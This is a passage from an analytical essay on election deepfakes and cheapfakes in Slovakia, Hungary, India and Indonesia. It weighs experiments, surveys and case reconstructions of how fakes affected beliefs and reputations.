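All these studies score people on whether they judge an item correctly, and so treat a fake as having failed if people recognise it. Weikmann and colleagues point out in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers know much less about whether misleading images change people's beliefs than about whether people find them credible.

A deepfake can damage a politician's reputation even when viewers realize it is fake. Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber tested this in a 2021 experiment, published as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), they recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and questioned them three times within a week.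 Some watched a genuine political address, and others watched a deepfake. The American deepfake showed the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who had stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration. Voice actors supplied the words, and the pictures had small glitches.

Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos, but the deepfakes still lowered their opinions of the politicians. Opinions fell most among people who had liked the politician beforehand, partly because opponents' opinions were already low. Viewers' political views changed little, and the Americans who saw the Pelosi clip did not view the rioters more favorably.

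The fact-checks make it less likely that these averages hide a minority who believed the clip and turned sharply against the politician, while most viewers saw through it and kept their opinion. Some participants read a correction straight after the video, which lowered their belief in the clip further but did not repair the politician's reputation. If only believers had turned against the politician, convincing some of them that the clip was fake should have undone part of the damage.

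The Americans and the Dutch rejected the fake, but it still hurt the politician. This is a problem for the debate about whether distrustful publics are deceived or dismissive, because both sides assume that a fake can hurt a politician only if people accept it as real. If that were so, cynicism would at least protect people from fakes, but a cynical public may not get even that protection. A public that is excellent at telling real from fake, with no bias in either direction, could also remain open to this kind of harm.

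People also pass on things they don't believe. In the 16-country experiment, some participants said how likely they were to share each headline, and they were more willing to share the false ones than other participants were to believe them. A fake can therefore reach many people through others who would have called it false if asked.

Petrova notes that the Dutch trust the press more than Americans do, yet the two groups responded in almost the same way. A comparison of two countries can't show that trust is irrelevant, but if trust made a large difference to this kind of harm, some sign of it should appear here.

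Fact-checks may still help in some cases. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged reputations, while text versions did not. Fact-checks reduced the harm. The difference may lie in what the corrections covered. The American and Dutch corrections refuted the statements in the speech point by point, and a reader can learn that a claim about immigrants is wrong while still associating Buma with it, whereas a correction that clears somebody of corruption addresses the accusation itself.

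The harm to Pelosi and Buma had largely faded by the end of the week, which is reassuring when a fake appears midway through a parliamentary term. But the Irish bulletin appeared three days before the vote, and a smear with the same timing could still hurt its target on polling day.

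## Slovakia in 2023 and Hungary in 2026

Slovakia's best-known deepfake also came out just before a vote, in a country where few people trusted the news or the government. Hungarians trusted the news even less when they voted in April 2026, after the governing party and its allies had spent months publishing AI-made videos attacking the opposition. The party that the Slovak fake smeared lost its election, but in Hungary the party behind most of the fakes lost by almost 20 points.

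### The Slovak recording

On Thursday 28 September 2023, a video lasting 2 minutes and 13 seconds began to circulate. It showed a still photograph of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal, pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and another of Monika Tódová, who reports on corruption for the newspaper Denník N. Over the photographs, two AI-generated voices talked about buying votes in Roma settlements and how to pay Tódová without anyone noticing. The sound was so poor that the maker added subtitles. Tódová told the German newspaper taz, which investigated the case with the International Press Institute (IPI), that the voice sounded like hers but the content was so stupid that she just laughed.

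Slovakia had just begun its 48-hour election silence, when the media may not report on the election and politicians may not comment on it publicly. The table follows the reconstruction of the day's events in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (IPI and Kőváry Sólymos, 2023).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.04 | Somebody creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 10.43 | Russian state media report a claim by Russia's foreign intelligence chief that the United States is trying to fix the election for Progressive Slovakia |
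| 12.05 | Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posts the video on Telegram |
| About 15.05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| About 15.20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová a link |
| 15.45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start work on it |
| 15.58 | Denník N calls it a hoax |
| 16.41 | Police warn the public about manipulated videos and recordings |
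| 21.51 | AFP publishes its analysis |

Harabin had forwarded the video from a private Telegram account, and it has not been traced further back. The following evening he told Russian state television that there were many signs of a rigged election. Daniel Milo, who then ran the interior ministry's centre against hybrid threats, thought the recording and the Russian claim had similar features but could not prove a connection.

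Denník N denied the story within an hour of Marček's post, and the police followed 43 minutes later. AFP needed six hours, partly because it had no reliable tool for detecting AI-made audio and had to consult outside experts. Facebook then labelled Marček's post as false but left it up. The Slovak media regulator alerted Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, which blocked or deleted other copies, while Telegram did nothing.

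But the first denial came from the newspaper whose reporter the recording accused, and the second came from the police. Anyone who believed the recording would have expected both to deny it, so they resemble the hostile listener in the earlier calculation about corrections. Whoever made the fake had smeared one of the outlets best placed to expose it, whether by luck or design.

The criminal investigation has achieved little. In January 2024 a prosecutor turned down Tódová's request for an investigation. *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, published by the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO), a research network led by Charles University in Prague, reports that the police had thought the recording too unpersuasive to justify one. In March an update to Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist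 Monika Tódová* (2023) welcomed a new investigation. The police then questioned Marček, who told them he didn't know what a deepfake was, but they did not interview Harabin or ask technical experts to examine the metadata. They halted the case in October 2024 because they couldn't trace the culprit. After Tódová complained, the prosecutor ordered them to look for the author, the third time the police had taken up the case. No result seems to have become public since.

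### How many people heard it

Estimates of the audience range from tens of thousands to over 100,000, mostly because they count different things. Harabin's Telegram post had about 13,000 views and Marček's Facebook posts about 50,000. AFP's Robert Barca put the total at over 100,000 views, plus 30,000 for one Instagram post. CEDMO reported Barca's figure as at least 100,000 people, but one person can view a post several times. On the other hand, nobody could count the copies that people sent by email and WhatsApp.

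Even 130,000 views is modest in a country of 5.5 million, and hard to reconcile with the Reuters Institute's description of the recording as the most viral post of the campaign. Marček's posts drew fewer than 5,000 reactions, comments and shares, while a video in which Robert Fico, Šimečka's main rival, called Ukrainian soldiers fascists drew tens of thousands.

### Whether it swung the election

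Fico's party Smer won with 22.9% of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia came second with just under 18%. Foreign newspapers asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung, often assuming that Šimečka had been ahead.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that it is a mistake to attribute the election result to the recording, which came at the end of a long campaign. A chaotic coalition had collapsed in December 2022, and before the election only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government. Over half believed stories about election manipulation. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active since at least 2010 and had cast doubt on the 2019 and 2020 elections. Almost four in five Slovaks saw Russia as a traditional Slavic brother nation. Many people therefore already wanted what Fico was offering and suspected the manipulation that the recording seemed to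 confirm.

They also think the polls misled people. Šimečka led in the exit polls, but distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. This is a good argument because people answer exit polls after voting, so the recording could have changed their votes but couldn't have made the exit polls wrong. If the exit polls missed some of Fico's supporters, the polls before the election probably did too.

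Demény, Krekó and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Influence*, read the same numbers differently. Smer, not Šimečka, led the last polls before the vote, by 0.5 and 1.5 points, and it won by almost five. They suggest that the recording widened the gap and that the election silence kept parties and the media from refuting the recording. The silence can't have suppressed denials very effectively, since Denník N, AFP and the police all published them on the same day, but it may have kept the story off the television news.

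Slovaks cast almost three million valid votes, so one point is about 30,000 votes. To widen Smer's lead over Progressive Slovakia from 1.5 points to 4.9, the recording would have had to shift the margin by roughly 100,000 votes. That would take 50,000 people switching from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, since each switch counts twice. This is more than a third of the 130,000 known views, even if every view came from a different person and no Smer voter watched. Ordinary polling error is a much simpler explanation, because in a poll of 1,000 people chance alone can move the gap between two parties of this size by almost four points.

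None of this proves that the recording had no effect, and De Nadal and Jančárik don't claim that it had none. They are sceptical of the argument by Simon and colleagues that misinformation reaches too few people to matter, because the research behind it covers a limited range of countries and can miss what circulates on apps such as Telegram. They also worry about politicians who present a deepfake as genuine while claiming to believe it, as Harabin and Marček arguably did.

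### What Slovaks believed about election fraud

CEDMO and the polling company Ipsos ran three online surveys around the election, each with more than 2,000 people. In the first, from 31 August to 8 September, 51% thought a report about the possible rigging of the election was credible, and in the second, from 22 September to 1 October, 53% did. With samples of this size, a two-point rise could easily be due to chance. Over the same weeks, the share who believed that Ukrainians received more financial support than Slovak pensioners rose from 54% to 60%, although no well-known deepfake had promoted that claim.

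So most of the belief in fraud already existed three weeks before the recording appeared. The survey shows less clearly what the recording added, because six of the second wave's ten interviewing days came before its release on 28 September. If the interviews were spread evenly, a five-point jump among people interviewed on the last four days would have raised the overall figure by only two points. CEDMO could check for such a jump by splitting the answers by date.

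CEDMO's published results from the third survey, conducted from 13 to 25 October, give no new figure for belief in fraud. None of the three published summaries reports a question about the recording itself, so it is unknown how many Slovaks believed it or whether distrustful people believed it more often.

People considering a vote for Smer or for one of several nationalist and far-right parties were more likely to find the false reports credible. Smer voters were also more likely to doubt true ones. There is some sign that the wider public dismisses true reports too. In October, 55% of respondents rejected a true report about censorship in Russia, even though they found it the most credible of the reports they were shown. But Russia divides Slovaks so sharply that one report about it isn't enough to tell how they treat true reports in general.

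All the relevant parties accepted the result, including the far-right Republika, which narrowly missed the threshold for seats. The claim that Progressive Slovakia had rigged the election was hard to sustain once the party had lost. If it had won by a point, the same recording could have been much more dangerous.

### The Hungarian videos

The one fake that mattered in Slovakia was a recording by an anonymous forger. Hungary had dozens of fakes, mostly from the government's side, which often released them under its own name.

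Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz had governed for 16 years and controlled over 80% of the media, according to the Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026). Opposition politicians got less than 5% of the airtime on public television's main news bulletin between February and December 2025. The opposition's leader was Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party had become a serious force only in 2024. The National Resistance Movement, a campaign group close to Fidesz, attacked him online more actively than anyone else. One of its founders was on Fidesz's list of candidates.

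Demény and colleagues catalogued the main videos. All of those in the table are AI-made.

| Date | Publisher | What it showed | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | National Resistance Movement | Magyar in a straitjacket, muttering | 7.4 million |
| 28 October 2025 | Balázs Orbán, Fidesz campaign chief | Magyar announcing pension cuts, in words he never said | 500,000 |
| 31 October 2025 | National Resistance Movement | Magyar and a colleague dragging a young man off to the army | 10 million |
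| December 2025 | National Resistance Movement | A Tisza Santa Claus bringing families harmful gifts | 17 million |
| February 2026 | Viktor Orbán and the National Resistance Movement | Ursula von der Leyen, head of the European Commission, phoning Magyar with orders | 5.5 million |
| February 2026 | Fidesz | A girl waiting for her father, whom soldiers capture and execute | 1.5 million |
| February 2026 | Ellenszél, an outlet linked to the opposition Democratic Coalition | Hungarians abroad saying they will vote for Orbán, then laughing | 141,000 to 330,000 each |

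These view counts are much higher than the number of people who watched. According to Meta's records, the Santa Claus video's 17 million views came from at least 1.9 million people. The Reuters Institute cites an estimate that AI-made videos of Magyar from one company run by a Fidesz ally were shown 650 million times on YouTube and Facebook, nearly 70 times for every person in Hungary.

Lee and Roache (2026), in *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán*, found 34 anonymous accounts that posted hundreds of AI-made videos, some showing talking animals. Russian groups also set up fake news sites to smear opposition figures, but the stories never reached the mainstream media.

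Few of the videos carried a label. Hungarian law didn't require one, and the EU's labelling rules were due to apply only from August 2026, four months after the vote. The National Resistance Movement left its videos unlabelled, according to an AFP story in The Sun Malaysia. Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) describes an AI-made video of Magyar that the Fidesz parliamentary group presented as fact. Orbán did tell his followers that the von der Leyen video was made with AI. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video* compares that video to the stylised film *Sin City*.

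Most of the videos were recognisable as AI without a label. The fact-checking site Lakmusz, whose work is the basis of EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), didn't fact-check videos like the phone call and the execution because it thought they were obviously AI. It found only a few realistic ones, including the pension speech. The government side's most important technique was the cheapfake. For example, Fidesz's youth wing edited a clip of the Tisza politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi saying that Hungary was not in a situation that called for compulsory military service. It cut the start of the sentence so that he seemed to be calling for it. The government repeated the false quotation in a pamphlet for pensioners, and the National Resistance Movement put the cut footage into its video of the young man and the army.

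### What Hungarians believed

The best evidence is one telephone poll of 1,000 adults that the company Medián conducted for the think tank Political Capital from 23 to 26 March 2026. Of the respondents, 73% had seen political videos on social media that they believed were made or altered with AI. Among them, 52% had at some point been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% (about 27% of all respondents) had believed one and later learned that it was fake.

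This figure covers respondents' whole experience of such videos, so it doesn't measure the share that the Fidesz videos deceived. Both it and the 73% also miss any fakes that respondents never recognised, as do the earlier surveys of exposure to disinformation. Only 53% of Fidesz supporters said they had seen such a video, against 88% of Tisza supporters. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer or recognised fewer. They rated their own ability to spot such videos at 3.2 out of 5, while Tisza supporters gave themselves more than 4, but nobody tested either group.

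Nine in ten respondents called the use of such videos in politics entirely unacceptable. Even if the remaining tenth were all Fidesz supporters, most Fidesz supporters must have agreed with the other side on this.

Political Capital found that 78% of government supporters accepted the claim behind many of the videos, that Ukraine and Western powers were trying to drag Hungary into the war, while 62% of the public rejected it. Political Capital also cites a separate survey in which the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, even though Fidesz was spending heavily to raise it. Perhaps the share would have fallen further without the videos. No published experiment or panel survey measures the videos' effect on beliefs or votes.

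A similar message had worked in 2022. In *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (Teczár, 2026), an interview with two Hungarian researchers, the social psychologist Péter Krekó says that more than half of voters in 2022 believed an opposition government would send Hungarian men to the front. Trust in news was higher in 2022 than in 2026, so Hungarians became harder to persuade as their trust in news fell.

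There are many other possible reasons. The war was four years old and no longer felt new. A scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case had damaged Fidesz's moral authority, and voters had a credible alternative for the first time in years. Meta and Google had stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU, on which Fidesz and its allies had spent €9.2 million in the first nine months of 2025, 87% of the Hungarian total. Magyar and investigative journalists also warned people about smears and Russian operations before they happened. Ágnes Urbán, the other researcher in the interview, thinks that the AI videos were too crude and came too soon, and that propaganda may have driven its opponents, especially young people, into politics. Krekó, Demény and colleagues add in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that voters had grown tired of government disinformation. All of these are plausible,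 but most come from a small group of experts explaining a result they already knew.

### Testing the views against both countries

The Hungarian government's claim about the war failed to convince most of the public, although Hungary should have been the easiest country in Europe to fool if low trust simply made people easier to deceive. That explanation fits Slovakia better, where distrust of the government went with a widespread belief in fraud that matched the recording. The difference may lie in who spread the fakes and whom they targeted. In Slovakia, outsiders spread a fake that accused a mainstream newspaper and a liberal party. In Hungary, the fakes came from the government and the media it controlled, so voters who distrusted those sources had good reason to doubt the fakes too.

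Hungarians' ratings of individual outlets also suggest scepticism more than cynicism. Telex reports that 49% found the broadcaster RTL reliable in 2026 and 44% the independent weekly HVG, while less than a quarter said the same of public media or the pro-government channel TV2. Although Hungary had the lowest general trust of 48 markets, its public still ranked independent outlets above those that broadcast the propaganda.

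Hungary also fits poorly with the view that low trust makes people dismiss everything. During the campaign, journalists published leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian leaders, including calls between the two foreign ministers. Hungarians had been watching deepfakes for months, so the government had a good opportunity to call the recordings AI-made. Instead it denied wrongdoing and complained about wiretapping, and Political Capital thinks the leaks hurt the government badly. Pollsters do not seem to have asked how many people thought the recordings were genuine. But if a liar's dividend had been available, someone would probably have tried harder to use it.

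Party loyalty fits what people believed in both countries well. Supporters of Smer and the far right were the most likely to believe in fraud, and only Fidesz's own supporters mostly accepted its story about the war. Loyalty explains less about why beliefs change. Many of the Hungarians who believed Fidesz in 2022 must have stopped believing it, and loyalty doesn't explain whether they left the party because they stopped believing it or the other way round.

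Neither election tests the danger of high trust, because none of the main fakes used a trusted broadcaster's name. A Russian network put the logos of reputable news organisations on videos about Hungary, but the videos were in English and hardly anyone in Hungary noticed them.

An election happens only once, so nobody can know how Slovaks would have voted without the recording, or Hungarians without the videos. Smer's victory therefore doesn't show that the deepfake worked. Nor does Orbán's defeat show that his videos failed, because he might have lost by 25 points without them. A single election can still disprove a claim that something always happens, and Hungary's disproves the claim that a public with very little trust in the news will believe whatever a well-funded campaign shows it.

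A better test may be possible within Hungary. Two Facebook pages ran 473 advertisements, many of them AI-made war videos, aimed only at one constituency near Budapest with about 76,000 voters. Researchers could compare the change in the Fidesz vote there with the change in similar constituencies nearby. The comparison would be imperfect, because voters there also saw other deceptive advertisements and the Fidesz candidate was the well-known justice minister, but it would still compare people who saw a great many of the videos with people who saw fewer.

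## India and Indonesia since 2023

In Hungary, the parties and their allies mostly used AI to attack opponents. Indian and Indonesian parties have also used it to promote their own side, by translating a candidate's speeches, softening his image or recreating a dead leader to campaign for them. *Generative Propaganda*, a study of India and Taiwan, classifies such material by whether its maker hides the use of AI and whether it promotes or attacks someone. Promotional material made openly with AI rarely deceives anyone, so the number of deepfakes is a poor measure of how many people believed something false.

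India and Indonesia were unusual in using deepfakes so early. In *On the way to deep fake democracy*, Łabuz and Nehring (2026) reviewed the world's election calendar in December 2023 and identified 85 relevant elections. They found press reports of deepfakes in only 11 countries' campaigns, including those of India and Indonesia, which were both still under way.

### The 2024 general election in India

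India voted in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024. Before voting began, two parties in the southern state of Tamil Nadu had used AI to recreate dead leaders. In January, an event for the DMK featured an AI video of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, praising his son's government. A month later, the rival AIADMK released a message in the cloned voice of J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016. Both had been chief ministers of the state, and almost every Tamil voter knew they had died.

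*Not Just Fake News* (2026), an essay published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, reports that living politicians used AI to make videos of themselves speaking other languages. Parties also phoned voters using cloned voices, and the magazine *WIRED* reported more than 50 million such calls in the two months before voting began. The candidates had approved the clones, but a voter who heard her MP greet her by name may well have thought he was really on the line. Nobody seems to have studied how many voters believed this.

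The best-known deceptive clips appeared to show the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi and urging people to vote for the opposition Congress party. Both actors complained to the police. Reuters counted more than half a million views in about a week. About 642 million people voted, so even if each view came from a different voter, the counted views would represent fewer than one voter in a thousand. The count excludes copies shared on WhatsApp. No published poll shows what viewers made of the clips.

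Most of the suspicious clips Indians reported were cruder than full deepfakes. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, set up a month before voting, asked people to send it doubtful clips over WhatsApp. World Economic Forum (2024) coverage says the unit received fewer full deepfakes than videos with synthetic sound, as well as many cheapfakes. The unit's head, Pamposh Raina, says in BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* that most of the items were made with simple editing. But people send in only clips they already doubt, so the most convincing fakes are probably missing from the unit's files.

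Limited evidence suggests that Indians were not much bothered by the use of AI in itself. In *Campaign Deepfakes and Affective Polarization*, Neyazi, Tan and Kuru (2025) had Indians read an article about an opposing party's use of deepfakes, and the readers became no more polarised in their feelings about parties, coalitions or leaders.

### What people forwarded on WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so researchers can see what circulates in private groups only if members hand it over. For *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella persuaded about 400 people in rural India to donate data from more than 1,000 groups, which contained over a million items. Garimella focused on about 2,000 that WhatsApp had labeled "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. WhatsApp applies this label once a message has passed through a chain of at least five people.

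Fewer than a dozen of those items (under 0.6%) were recognisably AI-made. Some were deceptive. People shared AI-made pictures of a gleaming new railway station at Ayodhya as if they were photographs. In one video, a muscular Hindu monk made hateful remarks about Muslims.

The low share depends on when Garimella looked and on what a person can recognise. The data come from 2023, before the general election, when AI tools were still weak in Hindi. Garimella found no AI-written text, perhaps because nobody can reliably spot it. A repeat study today would surely find much more AI content. The 400 volunteers were also not a random sample.

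Garimella's explanation for the low share may hold even if the share changes. The governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has spent more than a decade building a network of people who write political content and spread it through WhatsApp groups. Producing messages was already easy, so software that makes them faster adds little. Simon and colleagues argue that misinformation is limited by what people want to see, whereas Garimella argues that it is limited mainly by who can distribute it. On Garimella's account, a well-organised party gains more from AI than an anonymous forger does, because it already has a way to distribute the result.

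*Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to compare India with Indonesia. It counted all kinds of misinformation together, without separating out AI-generated content.

| | Village in Jharkhand, India | University students, Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| People who donated data | 31, all Hindu men | 74, 78% of them women |
| Period | June to August 2023 | March to July 2024 |
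| Messages forwarded many times | 604 | 177 |
| Share that were misinformation | 26% | 30.5% |
| Misinformation that fact-checkers had already debunked | 60 of 158 | 17 of 53 |
| Main subjects of the misinformation | Party politics and religion; 44% was anti-Muslim | Health and religion |

The four-point gap between the two shares could easily be due to chance. The groups are also too different to represent their countries, and the Indonesian data begin after that country's election. Still, the method doesn't give the same result everywhere, since the share in Colombia was only 10.5%.

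Garimella and colleagues found at most one false item in each country that another group member had challenged. They call the lack of challenges passive acceptance and say that fact-checks probably never reach the groups.

But a group can be silent for other reasons. Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025), an article about research by the political scientists Sumitra Badrinathan, Simon Chauchard and others, describes misinformation moving through families and caste groups "where trust is personal". Children learn to defer to their elders, so they don't question what an uncle forwards. A nephew who says nothing may believe the message, disbelieve it or not have read it. The WhatsApp data can't distinguish between these cases, so they measure how much false material people receive but not how much of it they believe.

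The same article also suggests why a national figure for trust in institutions could miss what matters in India. If the person who forwards a clip counts for more than the outlet that made it, somebody with no faith in newspapers or the government can still readily believe a clip from her uncle.

### The Tamil Nadu recordings

India also has one of the best-documented cases of a politician dismissing a recording as fake. In April 2023, K. Annamalai, the BJP's leader in Tamil Nadu, released a 26-second clip in which a voice like that of the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, accused members of his own party, the DMK, of illegally amassing about $3.6 billion. Thiaga Rajan said the recording was fabricated by machine. Days later, Annamalai released a 56-second clip in which the voice criticised the DMK and praised the BJP.

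The magazine *Rest of World* asked deepfake specialists to examine both clips, with help from the human rights organisation Witness, and published the results that July. The specialists could not agree about the first clip, which was short and noisy, but all of them judged the second authentic.

A recording that can't be verified therefore helps people deny an authentic one. Thiaga Rajan's supporters could dismiss the second clip without showing it was fake, because nobody could prove the first one real and both came from a political opponent. The specialists also gave their verdict more than two months after the clips came out, when most people had lost interest.

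It is hard to say whether he benefited from the liar's dividend. In May 2023 the chief minister moved him from finance to information technology, a clear demotion, but he stayed in the cabinet. Pollsters do not seem to have asked Tamil voters whether they believed him, so the case shows that a politician will try the excuse, but not that a low-trust public accepts it.

### State elections since 2024

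Indian parties kept using AI in the state elections that followed. In January 2025, shortly before the Delhi election, the Aam Aadmi Party shared a misleading video, according to a review of that year by the fact-checking site Alt News. Before Bihar voted that November, the state's Congress party posted an AI video in which Modi's late mother scolded him in a dream, and a court ordered the party to remove it. In September 2025, ahead of Assam's 2026 election, the BJP's branch there posted AI scenes of Muslims taking over the state if the party lost power.

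Few people could have mistaken the Bihar or Assam video for real footage. The Bihar video caused offence. The Assam video played on a fear already common in the WhatsApp messages from Jharkhand, where Garimella and colleagues found claims that Muslims would become the majority unless Hindus voted for the BJP. An AI label, which the Election Commission began to require in October 2025, would have done little to change either video's effect.

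Fakes presented as real also continued. In September 2025, X users shared a picture of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi with a woman they called a drug lord's daughter. Alt News compared it with a photograph of the two from years earlier and noticed that Gandhi looked older, but the woman had not aged and was wearing the same clothes and sunglasses. An AI model had plenty of recent pictures of Gandhi to work from and none of her. Alt News then made a similar image from the old photograph.

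No survey measured what voters believed in any of these cases. The closest evidence is a 16-country experiment by Arechar and colleagues, in which Indian participants were among the least able to tell true headlines from false ones, but it was run in 2021 and used text about Covid-19.

### Indonesia's 2024 campaign

Indonesia elected Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and a former general, as president on 14 February 2024. His campaign had covered streets and social media with an AI-made cartoon of him. *The Dark Side of Generative AI in Prabowo Subianto's Presidential Campaign* (Columbia Political Review, 2024) describes the cartoon as a doe-eyed grandfather who danced with his cat and whom supporters called "gemoy", or cuddly. Prabowo himself had been accused of human rights abuses under the dictator Suharto and had gone into exile after Suharto fell.

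In January 2024, 16 years after Suharto's death, a politician from Golkar, the party Suharto founded, posted a lifelike AI-generated video of him in a batik shirt. In the video, Suharto urged people to vote for Golkar's candidates, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. Thai PBS World's *Indonesia CSOs fight “deep fake” elections* describes it as an appeal for Prabowo, whom Golkar was backing. Erwin Aksa, the party's deputy chairman, said in a CNN report carried by KTVZ that the video was meant to remind people how important their votes were.

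Neither the cartoon nor the dead dictator could fool many people about a fact, but Ika Ningtyas, who coordinates fact-checking at the news organisation Tempo, told Rappler that the AI cartoons were a new form of information manipulation. In *Political Advertising With the Use of Deep Fakes*, Łabuz and Strnad (2025) make the related point that such advertising lets politicians change their characteristic features and hide their weaknesses.

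Politicians have always hired people to improve their image, and part of what was new in Indonesia's 2024 election was the audience. Voters born after 1980 made up 56.5% of the electorate, according to the Reuters Institute, and the youngest were not yet born when Suharto fell in 1998. Global Voices' *Lessons from Indonesia's 2024 election* (2024) reports that Prabowo got most of his support from millennials and Generation Z. Some of them may have been more familiar with the cartoon than with Prabowo's past as a general. But they may also have liked his policies or his running mate, the 36-year-old son of the popular outgoing president, and nobody has separated these effects.

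Trust in institutions has little to do with this kind of persuasion. Young voters in Jakarta can find a dancing grandfather charming whether or not they trust newspapers.

### How many Indonesians believed two hidden fakes

Two other clips from the campaign were meant to deceive. One showed Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic, which would have made him look more devout to Muslim voters. The other was a fake audio recording of Surya Paloh, chairman of the NasDem party, scolding its presidential candidate, Anies Baswedan.

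Indonesia, unlike Slovakia, Ireland and India, has a national survey that asked people about particular fakes while they were circulating. The Singapore research institute ISEAS (2024) and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia interviewed 2,020 eligible voters face to face in 34 provinces. They interviewed 1,919 of them twice, before the official campaign and again between 2 and 9 February, just before the vote. Interviewers showed or played both fakes to every respondent. The table gives the results from Fulcrum, the institute's commentary site.

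| Fake | Had come across it before | Believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Video of Prabowo speaking Arabic | 19% | 28% |
| Audio of Paloh scolding Anies | 23% | 18% |

Roughly one Indonesian voter in five had already come across each clip. The half a million views of the Bollywood clips suggest a far smaller share in India. Most people did not believe either clip, but more than a quarter believed the Arabic speech. If all of Indonesia's roughly 200 million voters had seen it, that share would be over 50 million people.

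The researchers found that belief was selective, which ISEAS defines as accepting or rejecting disinformation about candidates according to one's own beliefs and loyalties. That fits the view that partisanship decides who believes a fake, but it doesn't fully explain the gap between the two clips. Prabowo won almost 59% of the vote and Anies about 25%, so roughly three quarters of voters had some reason to enjoy a recording that humiliated Anies, while fewer had a reason to want Prabowo to speak good Arabic. If loyalty alone determined belief, more people should have believed the Anies recording, but belief in it was ten points lower. People may find a voice alone less convincing than a face, or be readier to believe something flattering than something nasty.

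The two figures cover only fake clips, so they can't show whether the people who rejected the clips could recognize fakes or would have rejected genuine clips too. Playing a genuine clip of each candidate in the same interviews would have shown which.

*Disinformation and Election Propaganda* (Wihardja, Muhtadi and Sue-Ann 2026), the full study of the survey, also assesses how far voters trusted social media and messaging apps as sources of election information. This is the closest that research in either country has come to measuring trust and belief in disinformation among the same people. But trust in WhatsApp is not institutional trust, and may even be its opposite. A voter can trust WhatsApp messages because her family sends them, yet distrust the election commission. The survey would be more useful here if it had asked about trust in both WhatsApp and the commission.

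### The finance minister and the teachers

Indonesia's most serious case came 18 months after the 2024 election, when a doctored clip of the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, circulated just before a crisis in August 2025. Murfianti, Hidayah and Purnama (2026) argue in *From persuasion to panic* that disinformation around the election had already begun to present politics as an unfolding crisis.

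| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | In a speech in Bandung, Sri Mulyani asks whether the state should pay for all of teachers' and lecturers' salaries |
| 9 August | Tempo reports the genuine remark |
| Mid-August | A clip spreads in which she seems to call teachers a burden on the state |
| 19 August | She and her ministry call the clip a hoax |
| 25 August | Students begin protests against lawmakers' pay and benefits |
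| 28 August | A police vehicle kills Affan Kurniawan, a motorcycle taxi driver, at a protest in Jakarta |
| 30 and 31 August | Crowds loot the homes of four lawmakers and, early on the 31st, Sri Mulyani's |
| By 9 September | President Prabowo has replaced her |

Officials' accounts of how the clip was made don't quite match. In Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025), Sri Mulyani calls it a deepfake but also says it consists of spliced pieces of her real speech. Her ministry told the news agency Antara that it was "a deepfake and an edited excerpt". The clip was a cheapfake if its maker only cut and rearranged her words, but a deepfake if AI supplied the word "burden". Marbun (2025), in *Manifestasi Post Truth*, says that AI imitated her face, voice and manner of speaking and that the maker also cut the original speech. But Marbun relies on press reports,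 and two of their headlines attribute the finding to the minister or the ministry. None of these accounts cites a forensic test.

Anyone could have compared the clip with the full speech on YouTube. When the original is available, this comparison is a better defence than forensic analysis because viewers don't have to trust the ministry. Šimečka and Tódová couldn't defend themselves this way because they had no genuine conversation to publish.

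Many people were fooled, at least at first. Ika Idris of Monash University writes in *Elites vs. Ordinary People*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that even university professors shared the clip. Marbun reports that the fake drew tens to hundreds of thousands of views and shares, while the correction drew little engagement. Sri Mulyani had turned off comments on the Instagram account she used for her denial. The outrage continued after the denial. Neither Idris nor Marbun says how many people believed the clip.

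That could mean people dismissed the denial, as the hostile listener in the earlier calculation would. A simpler explanation is that the denial did not address what they were angry about. The genuine remark was unpopular too, and *Sri Mulyani on low teachers' salaries* (Estherina, 2025) had reported it ten days before the denial. VOI's *The Real Burden Of The State Is Corruptors, Not Teachers* accepts that the clip was a hoax but argues that the government does regard teachers as a burden, quoting an education campaigner who criticises the real speech. A reader of that article would know the clip was fake and think just as badly of the minister. Idris thinks the clip felt true because it matched a familiar story about elites who despise ordinary people, and that its authenticity came to seem secondary.

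### Whether the clip led to the looting

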